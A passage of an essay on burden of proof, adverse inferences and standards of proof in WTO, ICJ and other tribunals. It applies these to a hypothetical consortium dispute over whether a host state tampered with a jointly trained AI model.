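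Despite the correction, the ban failed because the Appellate Body confirmed that the Europeans had to base it on a risk assessment and had not done so. It noted that the complainants had made a prima facie case on this point, although the panel had not required one. The European Commission nonetheless welcomed the Appellate Body's report, which reversed two of the panel's three main conclusions.

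A consortium treaty will probably contain a sentence such as "the host shall ensure the integrity of the model". Under the reasoning in the hormones case, this wording does not require B to prove that it kept the model safe, though A might read it that way. Members who want B to bear that burden must say so in the treaty. They should also list the defences by name because, as Kim points out, the Appellate Body never drew a clear line between an exception, which the defendant must prove, and a provision that limits the scope of a rule.

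A prima facie case must also contain certain elements. In a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling, the panel helped the complainant, Antigua, by identifying laws that Antigua's submission had not specifically mentioned, and the Appellate Body objected. According to Kim, it required a complainant to identify at least the challenged measure and the provision it relies on, and to explain why the two conflict. A would therefore have to say more than "the model is bad on our grid". It could name the checkpoint that came out of B's stage, cite the ban on tampering, and explain why the drop from 88 to 62 percent suggests a deliberate change rather than forgetting. That explanation would be difficult with only behavioural tests.

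### What "prima facie case" leaves unclear

In *Burden of Proof, Prima Facie Case and Presumption* (2008), the American law professor John Barceló argues that the Appellate Body's vocabulary is dangerously vague. He points out that one panel could read "prima facie case" as requiring overwhelming proof from the complainant, while another could accept rather weak proof and then put the whole burden on the defendant. He would drop the term, along with "presumption" and "burden shifting". The complainant would always have to persuade the panel of its claim, and the defendant would always have to persuade it of any defence.

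When the evidence is evenly balanced, B loses if the full burden of proof has passed to it, but A loses if only the burden of production has.

WTO practice had moved towards Barceló's position before he wrote. In a 1999 case about American trade sanctions, the panel held that if the evidence was evenly balanced, it had to give the defending party the benefit of the doubt. According to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002), Korea argued in a dispute over its limits on dairy imports that a panel must first decide whether the complainant has made a prima facie case, and may not just weigh all the evidence at the end. The Appellate Body found no such requirement in the treaties, so a panel may look at the defendant's evidence without first announcing that the complainant has met that standard.

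Horn and Mavroidis (2009), in *Burden of Proof in Environmental Disputes in the WTO*, call it misleading to picture a dispute as a tennis match, in which one side need not move until the ball comes over the net. Ahmad and Malkawi (2017), in *The burden and order of proof in WTO claims*, note that a panel decides only at the end whether the complainant has met its burden. The sequence in the wool shirts case is therefore best understood as the order in which a panel reasons, since both sides usually submit their evidence long before the panel decides anything.

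This answers Barceló on substance, but Horn and Mavroidis use "burden of persuasion" for the amount of proof that requires the other side to respond, while Barceló uses it for the burden that never shifts. Dufour and Ouellet found in *Le fardeau de preuve* (2017) that WTO panels applied presumptions and prima facie cases quite inconsistently. A consortium can avoid the problem by stating in its treaty that the accuser loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, regardless of earlier exchanges between the parties.

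A consortium also needs more from a panel than a WTO member does. Horn and Mavroidis observe that WTO dispute settlement aims only to decide whether the complainant's claim is valid, not to discover the truth. If A fails to prove tampering, the seven members will still have a model that gives poor advice about A's grid, and they will need the logs to repair it.

### When the accused holds the evidence

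An accuser often cannot get the evidence that would prove its claim. Ahmad and Malkawi complain that international tribunals treat such parties unfairly. They contrast this with the English and American doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which they describe as moving the burden to the party with easy access to the evidence.

A consortium could leave the whole burden of proof on the accuser, shift only the burden of production to whoever controls the evidence, or presume the host at fault when records it had to keep are missing.

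Leaving the whole burden of proof on A is simple, and it protects hosts from members who make vague charges in order to look through a rival's computers. But if B can win by withholding its logs, it will hand them over only when they help its case, and future hosts will learn to do the same.

The ICJ has softened this rule. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain's claim over mines in Albanian waters, it held that a state's exclusive control of its territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because a victim can rarely get direct proof from inside another state, it may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. A could ask for the same latitude, since B alone controlled the machines. Its argument would be weaker than Britain's because ten of the forty people with access worked for the joint laboratory, and A might get evidence from them.

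Shifting the burden of production would require B to hand over its logs, but A would still have to prove tampering. The ICJ came close to this in 2010, in a case Guinea brought on behalf of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. Guinea said the Congolese authorities had denied him certain procedural rights. The Court held that an applicant cannot normally be expected to prove that something did not happen, while a public authority that followed its procedures can usually produce records showing that it did. It added that the right approach depends on the type of fact in dispute. This approach suits AI training because the software creates most of the records automatically.

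Presuming fault is the most far-reaching option. The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar approach to prisoners: if a person enters custody healthy and comes out injured, the state must give a plausible explanation, or the court will hold it responsible. A could likewise argue that the model was working properly when it entered B's custody. But a model can get worse through ordinary forgetting, whereas people are seldom injured in a cell without anyone knowing why.

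A narrower presumption would apply only if B failed to keep records that the treaty required. This would give hosts a strong reason to keep good logs and spare the panel an argument about what the missing ones contained. Its worst defect is that an intruder who wanted to turn the members against B could exploit it by damaging the model, even crudely, and deleting the logs. B would then have to prove its innocence without them.

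| What happens | A bears the whole burden | B must produce its records | Fault presumed if records are missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B hands over everything and the evidence is evenly balanced | A loses | A loses | A loses |
| B hands over summaries only | A probably loses | The panel may infer that the raw logs would hurt B | B loses unless it disproves tampering |
| A disk failure destroys the logs | A probably loses | Little or no inference if B proves the failure | B loses unless it disproves tampering |
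| An intruder deletes the logs | A probably loses | Little or no inference if B proves the break-in | B loses unless it disproves tampering |

The middle rule is the best of the three for penalizing B because it distinguishes a host that will not produce its records from one that cannot. The presumption would be reasonable for a smaller consequence. If B has no usable logs, whatever the reason, the members could presume that its stage was unreliable, repeat it elsewhere, and charge B part of the cost. They would not be finding that B had tampered with anything. Nuclear inspectors also draw conclusions from missing records without having to prove what a state did.

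### What tribunals have inferred from silence

The middle rule depends on the panel's power to draw an adverse inference, that is, to conclude something against a party because it withheld evidence it could have supplied. International tribunals generally accept that they have this power but use it sparingly.

The leading WTO decision arose from Brazil's complaint that Canada was subsidising exports of regional aircraft. The panel asked Canada for details of the financing of one sale to an American airline. Canada refused, saying the information was commercially confidential and the panel's procedures did not protect it well enough. The panel drew no inference from the refusal and found the subsidy unproved, and Brazil appealed.

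In *Canada – Measures Affecting the Export of Civilian Aircraft* (1999), the WTO Appellate Body held that members must answer a panel's requests promptly and fully. Canada had argued that it did not have to answer because Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case. The Appellate Body replied that a party cannot decide for itself whether its opponent has made such a case, and that a panel may need the requested information to decide this. It also confirmed that a panel may draw adverse inferences from a refusal, as conclusions from the facts rather than as punishment.

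Brazil still lost the point. The Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, but it would not overturn the panel for declining to do so. In *Dispute Settlement*, the Government of Canada, which had withheld the documents, later drew other members' attention to the ruling on adverse inferences. Brazil acted sooner in its next aircraft case against Canada. In a letter contained in the WTO's *Communication of 21 May 2001 from Brazil to the Panel* (2001), it asked the panel to request Canada's documents on its aircraft financing going back to 1 January 1995, and it named the funding bodies and the manufacturer.

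If B's treaty had the same rule, B could not refuse to hand over the logs by arguing that 400 questions prove nothing. It would have to answer the panel first and dispute the weight of A's tests later. A should follow Brazil's example and ask early for particular records, such as the access log for the specialist collection and the checkpoints for days one to thirty.

*Turkey – Rice*, decided by a panel in 2007, comes closest to the running case because Turkey also offered summaries. The United States alleged that Turkey was secretly blocking rice imports at the normal tariff rate by refusing the certificates that importers needed. Turkey answered that it had granted 2,242 certificates and approved about 95 percent of applications. The panel asked for copies with the confidential parts blacked out, and for 56 applications that Turkey had initially rejected, which the United States considered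 the most important evidence. Turkey supplied summaries and a list of rejections with reasons, but said its criminal law prevented it from handing over the documents.

Turkey later offered to show the 56 applications to the panel alone. The panel refused because WTO rules forbid private communication with one party, and it noted that Turkey had never asked for special protection of confidential information. It then ruled against Turkey on this claim. The panel's draft report called its conclusions "adverse inferences", but the panel changed the phrase to "appropriate inferences" at the request of the United States.

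The panel treated Turkey's refusal as one fact to weigh with the evidence the United States had produced. The United States had several letters rejecting applications, and documents in which a senior official recommended suspending certificates for a time. It also had a letter from a Turkish minister promising that certificates would be available again from April 2006, which implied that they had not been available before. A has no comparable evidence. A panel that followed *Turkey – Rice* would give B's summaries little weight, since nobody can check them against the logs, but it would probably want some further sign of tampering before it found against B. A sudden fall in the score between two daily checkpoints might be enough, if B hands them over.

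The ICJ has been more cautious. Its statute allows it to call for documents and to take formal note of a refusal, but does not specify the consequences of refusing. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania claimed that British warships had passed through the strait as a show of force. The Court asked Britain for the naval orders behind the voyage. Britain refused, pleading naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court held that it could not draw conclusions from the refusal that differed from those the actual events supported.

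This approach is defensible when a court knows a good deal about the events, as the ICJ did from the ships' movements and the testimony of people on board. The consortium's members know very little about what happened inside B's centre between the first day and the thirtieth, so a panel that ignored B's refusal would have almost no evidence.

In the ICJ's 2007 Bosnia genocide case, the available papers of the Yugoslav Supreme Defence Council had parts blacked out. Bosnia twice asked the Court to call on Serbia for complete copies, and Serbia objected that the hidden passages were military secrets. The Court declined, observing that Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources, especially the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. It noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions, but did not say whether it had drawn any. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing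 that the complete papers could be expected to clarify the central questions of intent and attribution.

The Bosnian case is the worst of these models for a consortium because nobody can tell what difference the missing documents made. The Court did not request them, so it avoided an outright refusal from which it might have had to draw an inference. A consortium's rules could require its panel to decide each request for records in writing, set a date for compliance, and state in its report what it inferred from any refusal and why.

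### How much a refusal is worth

The weight of a refusal depends on how often an innocent party would refuse too. Suppose the panel thinks, from the other evidence, that B is 40 percent likely to have tampered with the model. It also thinks a guilty host would withhold its raw logs 90 percent of the time, and an innocent host with defence work on the same machines would do so 60 percent of the time. B's refusal then multiplies the odds of tampering by 1.5, raising the probability from 40 to 50 percent. If an innocent host would refuse only 10 percent of the time, B's refusal multiplies the odds by 9, raising the probability from 40 to about 86 percent.

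The figures are invented, but they help explain why the panels hesitated. Canada had a plausible commercial reason for silence, whereas Turkey had not asked for the protection it said it needed. The figures are also a reason for a consortium to agree on a confidentiality procedure before anyone makes a charge. If a trusted engineer can remove the defence ministry's entries before A's representatives see the logs, an innocent host has little to fear from sharing them. Most innocent hosts will then comply, so a refusal will be much stronger evidence of tampering.

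An inference should also extend only to what the missing evidence would have shown. If B withholds its logs, a panel might infer that someone at the centre altered the model, but the refusal would add little to A's case that the state was responsible, since the logs would not contain a government order. The Serbian papers, by contrast, recorded the discussions of the country's leaders.

In the dairy case, Korea gave the panel an investigation report as background, and the panel relied on it in finding against Korea. Korea protested that this would discourage other states from volunteering documents. The objection has some merit, but a panel could hardly disregard relevant evidence just because the accused supplied it. A better response is to make withholding evidence worse for a host than disclosing it. An adverse inference does this if hosts expect panels to draw one.

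### The security excuse

B says it is protecting defence secrets, and states take such claims seriously. Governments that join a common project tend to reserve the right to withhold sensitive information, as the CERN and ITER treaties show. If B alone may decide when that right applies, the duty to produce records constrains it very little.

A WTO panel dealt with a similar claim in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). After its relations with Ukraine broke down in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. It relied on Article XXI of the WTO's main trade agreement, which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including a war or other emergency in international relations. Russia argued that no panel could review its decision.

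The panel held that it could review Russia's security claim, at least in part. Whether an emergency existed was a question of fact for the panel. A state has more freedom to define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and describe them clearly enough to show that they are genuine. The description must be more specific the further the situation is from armed conflict. The measure must also have some plausible connection with those interests, but the state otherwise decides what is necessary. Russia won because the conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the restrictions were not implausible as a way of protecting its interests.

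The case concerned trade restrictions, not withheld evidence. Article XXI has a separate clause that lets a state withhold information if disclosing it is something "which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". That clause does not mention war or emergency, so a state could argue that a panel has even less to review under it. A consortium that copied the article would probably give B a stronger excuse for withholding records than Russia had for its trade restrictions. The consortium should instead adopt the panel's reasoning and state that it applies to requests for records.

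B would then have to say what it was protecting, and "national security" would be too vague in peacetime. It might say that the logs show the timing and size of the defence ministry's calculations, which is specific and believable. That would justify removing the ministry's entries, but it would not plausibly justify withholding the daily checkpoints, which contain nothing from the ministry, or the record of who opened A's training data on the eleventh day.

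The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), brought by relatives of Polish prisoners killed by the Soviet secret police in 1940. Russia refused to give the court its decision to close the investigation into the killings, because the decision was classified. The judges held that Russia had not shown what security interest was at stake, and that the court could have protected a legitimate one by restricting access to the document or holding a closed hearing. They found that Russia had breached its duty to cooperate with the court, although most of the relatives' other complaints failed.

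That result would suit a consortium well. The members could find that B had breached its duty to produce records without deciding whether it had tampered with the model. An innocent but overly secretive host would then be held responsible only for withholding records.

If B's excuse is sound, the panel should draw no inference from the missing entries, but A will still lose if it needed them to prove its case. No rule of proof can fix this afterwards. The members could largely prevent it by requiring every host to train the joint model on machines that do no classified work, or at least to keep separate logs of that training.

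### The Appellate Body in 2026

The Appellate Body, which made most of these rules, is not functioning in 2026. The United States complained that its judges were exceeding their powers and blocked new appointments, which require consensus among WTO members. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a new appeal, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020.

Panels still hear cases, but a state that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and so keep the panel's report from becoming binding. The United States did this after panels ruled in December 2022 that the security exception did not cover its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. The Appellate Body never ruled on the security exception, so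 *Russia – Traffic in Transit* has only the authority of a panel report.

The reports on proof and withheld evidence remain useful, and panels still cite them. A consortium that borrows their rules should not also borrow the way judges are appointed. If all seven members had to agree on the judges, B could keep anyone from ever judging its logs by refusing its approval. The treaty could instead have an outside authority fill any seat that the members leave empty for more than, say, 30 days.

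## How strong the proof must be

Suppose the panel in the running case has all the evidence it will get, including B's logs and an outside team's repeat of the eleventh day of training. The panel is 98 percent confident that someone tampered with the model, which is about how confident it would be if it had started at 1 percent and then seen three independent alarms. If there was tampering, the panel thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that B's own staff did it.

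Whether A wins now depends on the standard of proof. Trade panels seldom hear charges as grave as sabotage, so the ICJ is a better guide. It has had to decide whether states laid mines, fired missiles or committed genocide, often when the accused state held the best evidence.

### More proof for graver charges

Neither the Statute nor the Rules of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a standard of proof. Farnelli (2022), in *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof*, argues that the Court has to choose one itself because national legal systems differ too much to supply a common rule. English courts require a fact to be more probable than not in civil cases and proved beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases. American courts sometimes use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", which requires a fact to be highly probable. French, German and Italian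 judges ask whether the evidence has convinced them. A consortium's panel would probably include people from several of these traditions, who could each read a phrase like "sufficient proof" differently.

The ICJ generally requires more certainty for graver charges. This approach goes back to *Corfu Channel*, the 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters. Two British destroyers struck the mines, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain suggested that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help, and produced a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen the ships loading mines. The Court held that so grave a charge "would require a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

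Britain won on a lesser charge, that Albania knew about the mines and failed to warn the ships, though the Court never established who had laid them. Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew. The Court accepted an inference instead, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts the Court sent to the coast reported that normal lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines.

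*Corfu Channel* therefore let victims use more kinds of evidence, but the evidence still had to be very convincing. A could run a test like the experts' by having an engineer replace a data file on a copy of B's system to see whether B's monitoring software reports the change. If it reports the change every time, B's managers probably knew about the real replacement within hours, and A could accuse them of failing to warn the other members, whoever replaced the file.

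In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court found evidence too weak even though it pointed clearly towards one state. The United States Navy had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988. When Iran sued, the United States pleaded self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had attacked it first. It blamed Iran for a missile that hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait, citing images of missile sites and testimony from Kuwaiti officers. The Court found this evidence insufficient to show that Iran had fired the missile.

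The United States also blamed Iran for a mine that damaged one of its warships. The navy had found other mines in the same area, with serial numbers matching those of mines on an Iranian ship it had captured earlier. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran and Iraq were at war, and each accused the other of laying mines. Iran did not win either, because the Court held that the American attacks, though not justified as self-defence, had not breached the treaty Iran relied on.

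Digital evidence often resembles those serial numbers. Tracing the file loaded on the eleventh day to an archive at B's centre would not show which of forty people had loaded it, or whether an intruder had chosen that archive to incriminate B.

The ICJ set its most demanding standard in the 2007 Bosnia genocide case, where it held that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive" and that the same standard applies to attribution. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

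Genocide also requires an intent to destroy a group, and governments rarely write that intent down. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* explains that a claimant may instead rely on a pattern of conduct if genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference from it. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), both sides' claims failed this test. The Court found that Serb forces had killed and abused many Croats, and that Croatian forces had killed Serbs, but it was not convinced that either side had intended to destroy the other group. It thought the Serb forces might instead have meant to drive Croats out of the territory.

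### The Myanmar judgment

The most recent case is the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, decided on 19 November 2026. Nine of the fifteen judges found Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, because of its military operations in 2017. The Court had never before found a state responsible for genocide.

The Court kept its earlier tests. It required fully conclusive evidence of genocide itself and a high level of certainty for breaches of the duties to prevent and punish it, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). Reasonable grounds for suspicion, a much lower threshold, are enough to require a state to investigate, according to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). The judgment therefore used at least three levels of certainty for the same events, depending on what the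 Court was deciding.

Myanmar had denied investigators access and controlled much of the evidence. The Court therefore allowed itself "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", according to Akin, but it did not lower the standard of proof or make Myanmar disprove the charge. The Court had taken the same approach in *Corfu Channel*, and A could rely on it if B denied the panel access to its machines.

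The judges also had to decide how far to trust the findings of a United Nations fact-finding mission, which had used a lower standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe". The Court found the mission's factual reports generally reliable because its methods were rigorous, but gave no weight to outsiders' legal conclusions. A consortium could treat a technical report the same way. Engineers may be able to say that a file changed on the eleventh day, but the panel must decide for itself whether that amounts to a breach by B.

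Myanmar argued that its army had been fighting insurgents, who had indeed attacked security posts. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) lists the facts the Court weighed against this explanation, including the selective targeting of the Rohingya, sexual violence and attacks on children. According to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the majority also thought that a wish to punish the population could not explain the scale and methods of the violence. The majority added that a state can intend to destroy a group and pursue a military aim at the same time.

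According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide, the six dissenting judges did not deny that the army had committed serious abuses, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for these abuses. They also thought the majority had weakened the standard of proof by adding up so much background material.

Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, observes that the judges agreed on the test but disagreed on which inferences the evidence permitted. He wants courts to ask first whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation, and then whether that explanation, if true, would exclude the alleged intent.

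Klamberg's method would work well for tampering. B's claim that the model forgot would exclude tampering, so the panel has to test it against the daily checkpoints and the scores on other thinly covered subjects. But suppose the logs show that B's engineers secretly loaded their own file, and B explains that they only wanted better answers about B's law. The evidence may well support this explanation, but it would not exclude tampering, because tampering means only a deliberate change that nobody had authorised, and the engineers made one. A does not have to prove that they wished to harm its grid, so A's task is easier in this respect than The Gambia's was.

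### When an insider's act counts as the state's

Nobody disputed that Myanmar was responsible for what its army did, but in the running case, responsibility may be the hardest question. The usual rules come from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

Under these articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its ministries, its armed forces and the officials who work in them. This holds even when an official exceeds his authority or disobeys orders, as long as he is acting in his official capacity. So if B's computing centre is a government body, B cannot escape responsibility by proving that a technician broke the centre's rules. B could argue that the technician acted privately, but tribunals have been reluctant to accept this when an official used the powers and equipment of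 his post.

It is less clear whether B is responsible if the centre is a company that B's government owns. Ownership alone does not make a company part of the state. B would be responsible only if the law had given the company public powers and the company was using them, or if the government had directed or controlled what the technician did. A consortium should remove this uncertainty by stating in its treaty that each member is responsible for the centre it provides, whatever the centre's legal form.

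A state is responsible for the acts of people who are not its officials if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, and the ICJ interprets control narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States controlled the operations in which they took place. The Court applied the same test in the Bosnian case and did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, although Serbia had supplied the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers. It held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and failing to help punish it.

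| Who altered the model | People with access | When B is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee of B's centre | 26 | If the centre is a state organ and the employee acted in that capacity, even against orders |
| Staff of the joint laboratory | 10 | If B's government instructed them or controlled the act |
| Engineer from the hardware company | 4 | If B's government instructed the engineer or controlled the act |
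| Outside intruder | Unknown | If B's government instructed the intruder or controlled the act |

A narrow test of control protects B from blame for people it did not command. But it also makes it easier for a government to avoid blame by working through a contractor and leaving no written orders, as a careful government would if it planned sabotage.

The lesser charges against Albania and Serbia suggest a partial remedy. The treaty could require every host to guard the model and promptly warn the others of any change it discovers. B would then answer for its own carelessness or silence, and A would not have to identify who changed the model. But a breach of this duty should not be treated as proof of tampering. A centre that failed to install a security update has been negligent, and the other members can hold it liable for the consequences without accusing it of sabotage.

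### Objections to the ICJ's standard

Lawyers have complained for decades that the ICJ does not state its standard of proof clearly. In *Oil Platforms*, Judge Rosalyn Higgins urged the Court to say what proof it requires for what kinds of facts. It has since become clearer about genocide but not about much else. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "fully conclusive" evidence is in practice the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks the Court would also require it for war crimes and crimes against humanity, but notes that Judge Hilary Charlesworth disagrees. Given such disagreement among specialists, a state can hardly predict whether its evidence will be enough.

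Farnelli defends the ICJ's practice. He thinks phrases such as "proof in a convincing manner" and "fully conclusive evidence" are mostly different names for familiar standards, and that the Court chooses among those standards fairly consistently, based on how grave the charge is and whether the other side has offered opposing evidence. He considers this flexibility a sensible part of judging. That may be so, but a consortium needs it less. The Court hears disputes about borders, fishing and war, while a consortium can foresee the charges its members might make and write a standard for each.

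Another complaint is that the standard is too high. In May 2026, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* argued that the Court's approach to evidence would make findings of genocide "institutionally rare". The Court made such a finding six months later, so the standard can be met. But the case had taken seven years, and the judges had satellite images, witnesses and the reports of UN investigators. More than 700,000 people had fled the country. Someone who replaces a file at a computing centre leaves far less evidence. If A had to produce fully conclusive evidence of who gave the order, a competent saboteur would almost always escape.

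The argument for a high standard is that a wrong finding against a state does grave damage and is hard to undo. ICJ judgments are final, and a government that a court has wrongly called a criminal will have little reason to cooperate with that court again. The argument is good when a finding leads to a penalty, but less convincing when it doesn't. It also leaves out what happens when a court wrongly clears the accused.

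English judges faced that problem in *Re B* (2008), a case about whether a child was at risk of abuse. Some earlier decisions had suggested that serious allegations needed stronger proof. Lady Hale, in the House of Lords, rejected this because the consequences were serious either way. The court might break up an innocent family or leave a child in danger. The judges therefore kept to the ordinary test of whether the fact was more likely than not.

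### Deriving the standard from the cost of errors

A short calculation generalizes Lady Hale's reasoning. Let p be the probability that the charge against B is true, K the harm from wrongly finding against B, and M the harm from failing to uphold a true charge.

If the panel finds against B, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × K. If it clears B, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × M. A finding against B is the better choice when

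(1 − p) × K < p × M.

Adding p × K to both sides gives K < p × (K + M), and therefore

p > K / (K + M).

The panel should find against B only if its confidence exceeds this threshold, p\*. If the two errors are equally harmful, p\* is 50 percent, which is the ordinary civil standard and Lady Hale's answer. If K is nine times M, p\* is 90 percent. If K is one nineteenth of M, p\* is 5 percent.

Invented costs for the running case show how far apart the thresholds can be. Repeating B's 30 days of training elsewhere costs €20 million, which the members waste if the model was sound. Putting a tampered model into use causes €380 million of damage to A's grid and to others. The threshold for repeating the stage is therefore 20/(20 + 380), or 5 percent.

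Expelling B requires much more certainty. Suppose that expelling an innocent B would cost the members, including B, a total of €900 million. Keeping a guilty B would cost them €100 million, since they have already repaired the model and can watch B closely. The threshold is then 900/1,000, or 90 percent. If the members had no good way of watching B, keeping a guilty B might cost €300 million, and the threshold would fall to 900/1,200, or 75 percent. Members who invest in monitoring can therefore demand stronger proof before expelling anyone.

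The formula also shows a weakness in the ICJ's habit of raising the standard with the gravity of the charge. A graver charge usually makes a wrong finding more harmful, but it often makes a missed one more harmful too. If K and M both double, p\* does not change. A charge that B sabotaged a power grid is graver than a charge that it made the model worse at poetry, but clearing a guilty B would also be much more dangerous. The gravity of the charge is therefore less relevant than what the members intend to do to B if they find against it.

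These thresholds depend on estimates of the harm from each kind of error, and governments will not agree on those estimates after an accusation. A will insist that a missed finding could black out its cities, and B that expulsion would ruin its computing industry. The members should settle the standards when they write the treaty, before any of them knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. Fairly rough estimates will do. If K is four times M instead of nine, the threshold falls from 90 percent to 80, and no panel can measure its own confidence precisely enough for that difference to matter much.

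### How the standard changes behaviour beforehand

The formula covers only how to respond to alleged tampering that is already over. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the American law professor Louis Kaplow argues that this leaves out much of what matters, because people adjust their behaviour to the standard before any case begins. A lower standard deters more wrongdoing, since more offenders expect to lose. But it also discourages harmless activity by people who fear a wrong finding. The best standard depends on the size of these two effects and can be quite different from K/(K + M).

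In a consortium, the harmless activity is hosting a stage. Suppose a state could gain €100 million by tampering, an honest host gains €10 million, and a finding of tampering costs the host €400 million. The invented figures below compare a lower and a higher standard of proof, and then the higher standard with better logs.

| | 90 percent standard | 75 percent standard | 90 percent standard, better logs |
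| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a guilty host loses its case | 20 percent | 35 percent | 30 percent |
| Expected penalty for tampering | €80 million | €140 million | €120 million |
| Chance that an honest host loses a case | 1 percent | 3 percent | 1 percent |
| Expected penalty for honest hosting | €4 million | €12 million | €4 million |

Under the 90 percent standard, the expected penalty for tampering is smaller than the gain. Lowering the standard to 75 percent deters tampering, but it also makes honest hosting unprofitable, and without hosts the consortium has no model to protect. With better logs, the members can keep the 90 percent standard, deter tampering and still attract hosts.

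Real governments do not calculate like this, and a state that tampers for military reasons may not care about €400 million. Still, Kaplow's argument is a reason not to choose a standard only by asking what would be fair to B now, because future hosts will also read the panel's decision.

### A scale tied to the consequence

The panel is 98 percent confident that someone tampered with the model, and 60 percent confident that, if so, B's staff did it. The probability that B's staff tampered with the model is therefore 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59 percent.

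This falls well short of the 90 percent needed to expel B. More work on the model would not help A, because even complete certainty about the tampering would raise the total only to 60 percent. A needs better evidence about who did it. To reach 90 percent overall, A would have to raise its confidence that B's staff were responsible from 60 percent to about 92 percent.

The panel's 60 percent estimate may also contain almost no evidence about what B's staff did. Of the forty people with access, 26 worked for B's centre, so someone who had read only the staff list would already put the figure at 65 percent. The rules should therefore require some evidence specific to the accused, such as a login, a message or a witness, before the panel may impose any penalty. Otherwise, B would be at greater risk of a penalty simply because it staffed its own centre.

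But the members can still act at 59 percent. They can set a separate standard of proof for each consequence and ask the panel to establish only the fact that justifies that consequence.

| Consequence | What the panel must establish | Standard | Running case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members repeat the stage elsewhere and share the cost | Someone tampered with the model | 5 percent | Met, at 98 percent |
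| Outside observers attend B's next stage | The tampering happened during B's stage | More likely than not | Met if the daily checkpoints confirm the date |
| B pays for the repeated stage | B failed to guard the model or to warn the others | Highly probable, about 75 percent | Needs evidence about B's security |
| The members suspend or expel B | B is responsible for the tampering | 90 percent | Not met, at 59 percent |

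The standards in the middle rows follow from the same formula. Observers are a moderate nuisance to an innocent host and a moderate protection against a guilty one, so the two errors are about equally harmful. A €20 million bill would hurt an innocent B more than letting a guilty B off would hurt the other members, who could split the cost. If wrongly charging B does three times as much harm as wrongly letting it off, the threshold is 75 percent.

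A panel using a scale like this could be tempted to compromise. Judges who are 59 percent sure that B is guilty may be uneasy about clearing it and make it pay for the repeated stage instead, which would amount to fining B for being under suspicion. To prevent this, each consequence in the table depends on a different fact. If B guarded the model properly and gave prompt warning, it owes nothing for the repeated stage, however strongly the panel suspects its staff.

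The treaty should state each standard in words and add the percentage as a guide. Lawyers from Paris and London may understand "highly probable" differently, but both will see that 75 percent is stricter than "more likely than not" and looser than near-certainty. The percentage should apply to the charge as a whole, because two facts that are each 92 percent likely may be only 85 percent likely to both be true.

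## Findings based on missing assurance

In the courts and panels described so far, an accuser usually has to prove that a state did something. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can report a state merely because it cannot establish that the state has kept its promise.

The promise comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which nearly every country without nuclear weapons has agreed not to acquire them and to let the Agency check its nuclear material. The Agency calls these checks safeguards. Inspectors look above all for diversion, the use of nuclear material for weapons. The Agency's 35-country Board of Governors decides what to do about their findings.

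A consortium could similarly ask whether it has enough assurance to use the output of B's stage, rather than whether B tampered with the model. That question is much easier to answer, but a carelessly written rule based on it could condemn an innocent host for failing to prove something that cannot be proved.

### Why the drafters avoided a duty to prove diversion

States negotiated the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, in the early 1970s. Paragraph 19 lets the IAEA's Board report a state when inspectors are "not able to verify" that its nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons.

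Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains this wording using an American review of the negotiations, declassified in the 1990s. The drafters thought inspectors were unlikely ever to find a bomb and would more probably find hints, such as equipment with no good civilian use. If the Board had to prove diversion, it could seldom act in time. For the same reason, paragraph 28 refers to diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors need not discover what someone intended to do with missing material.

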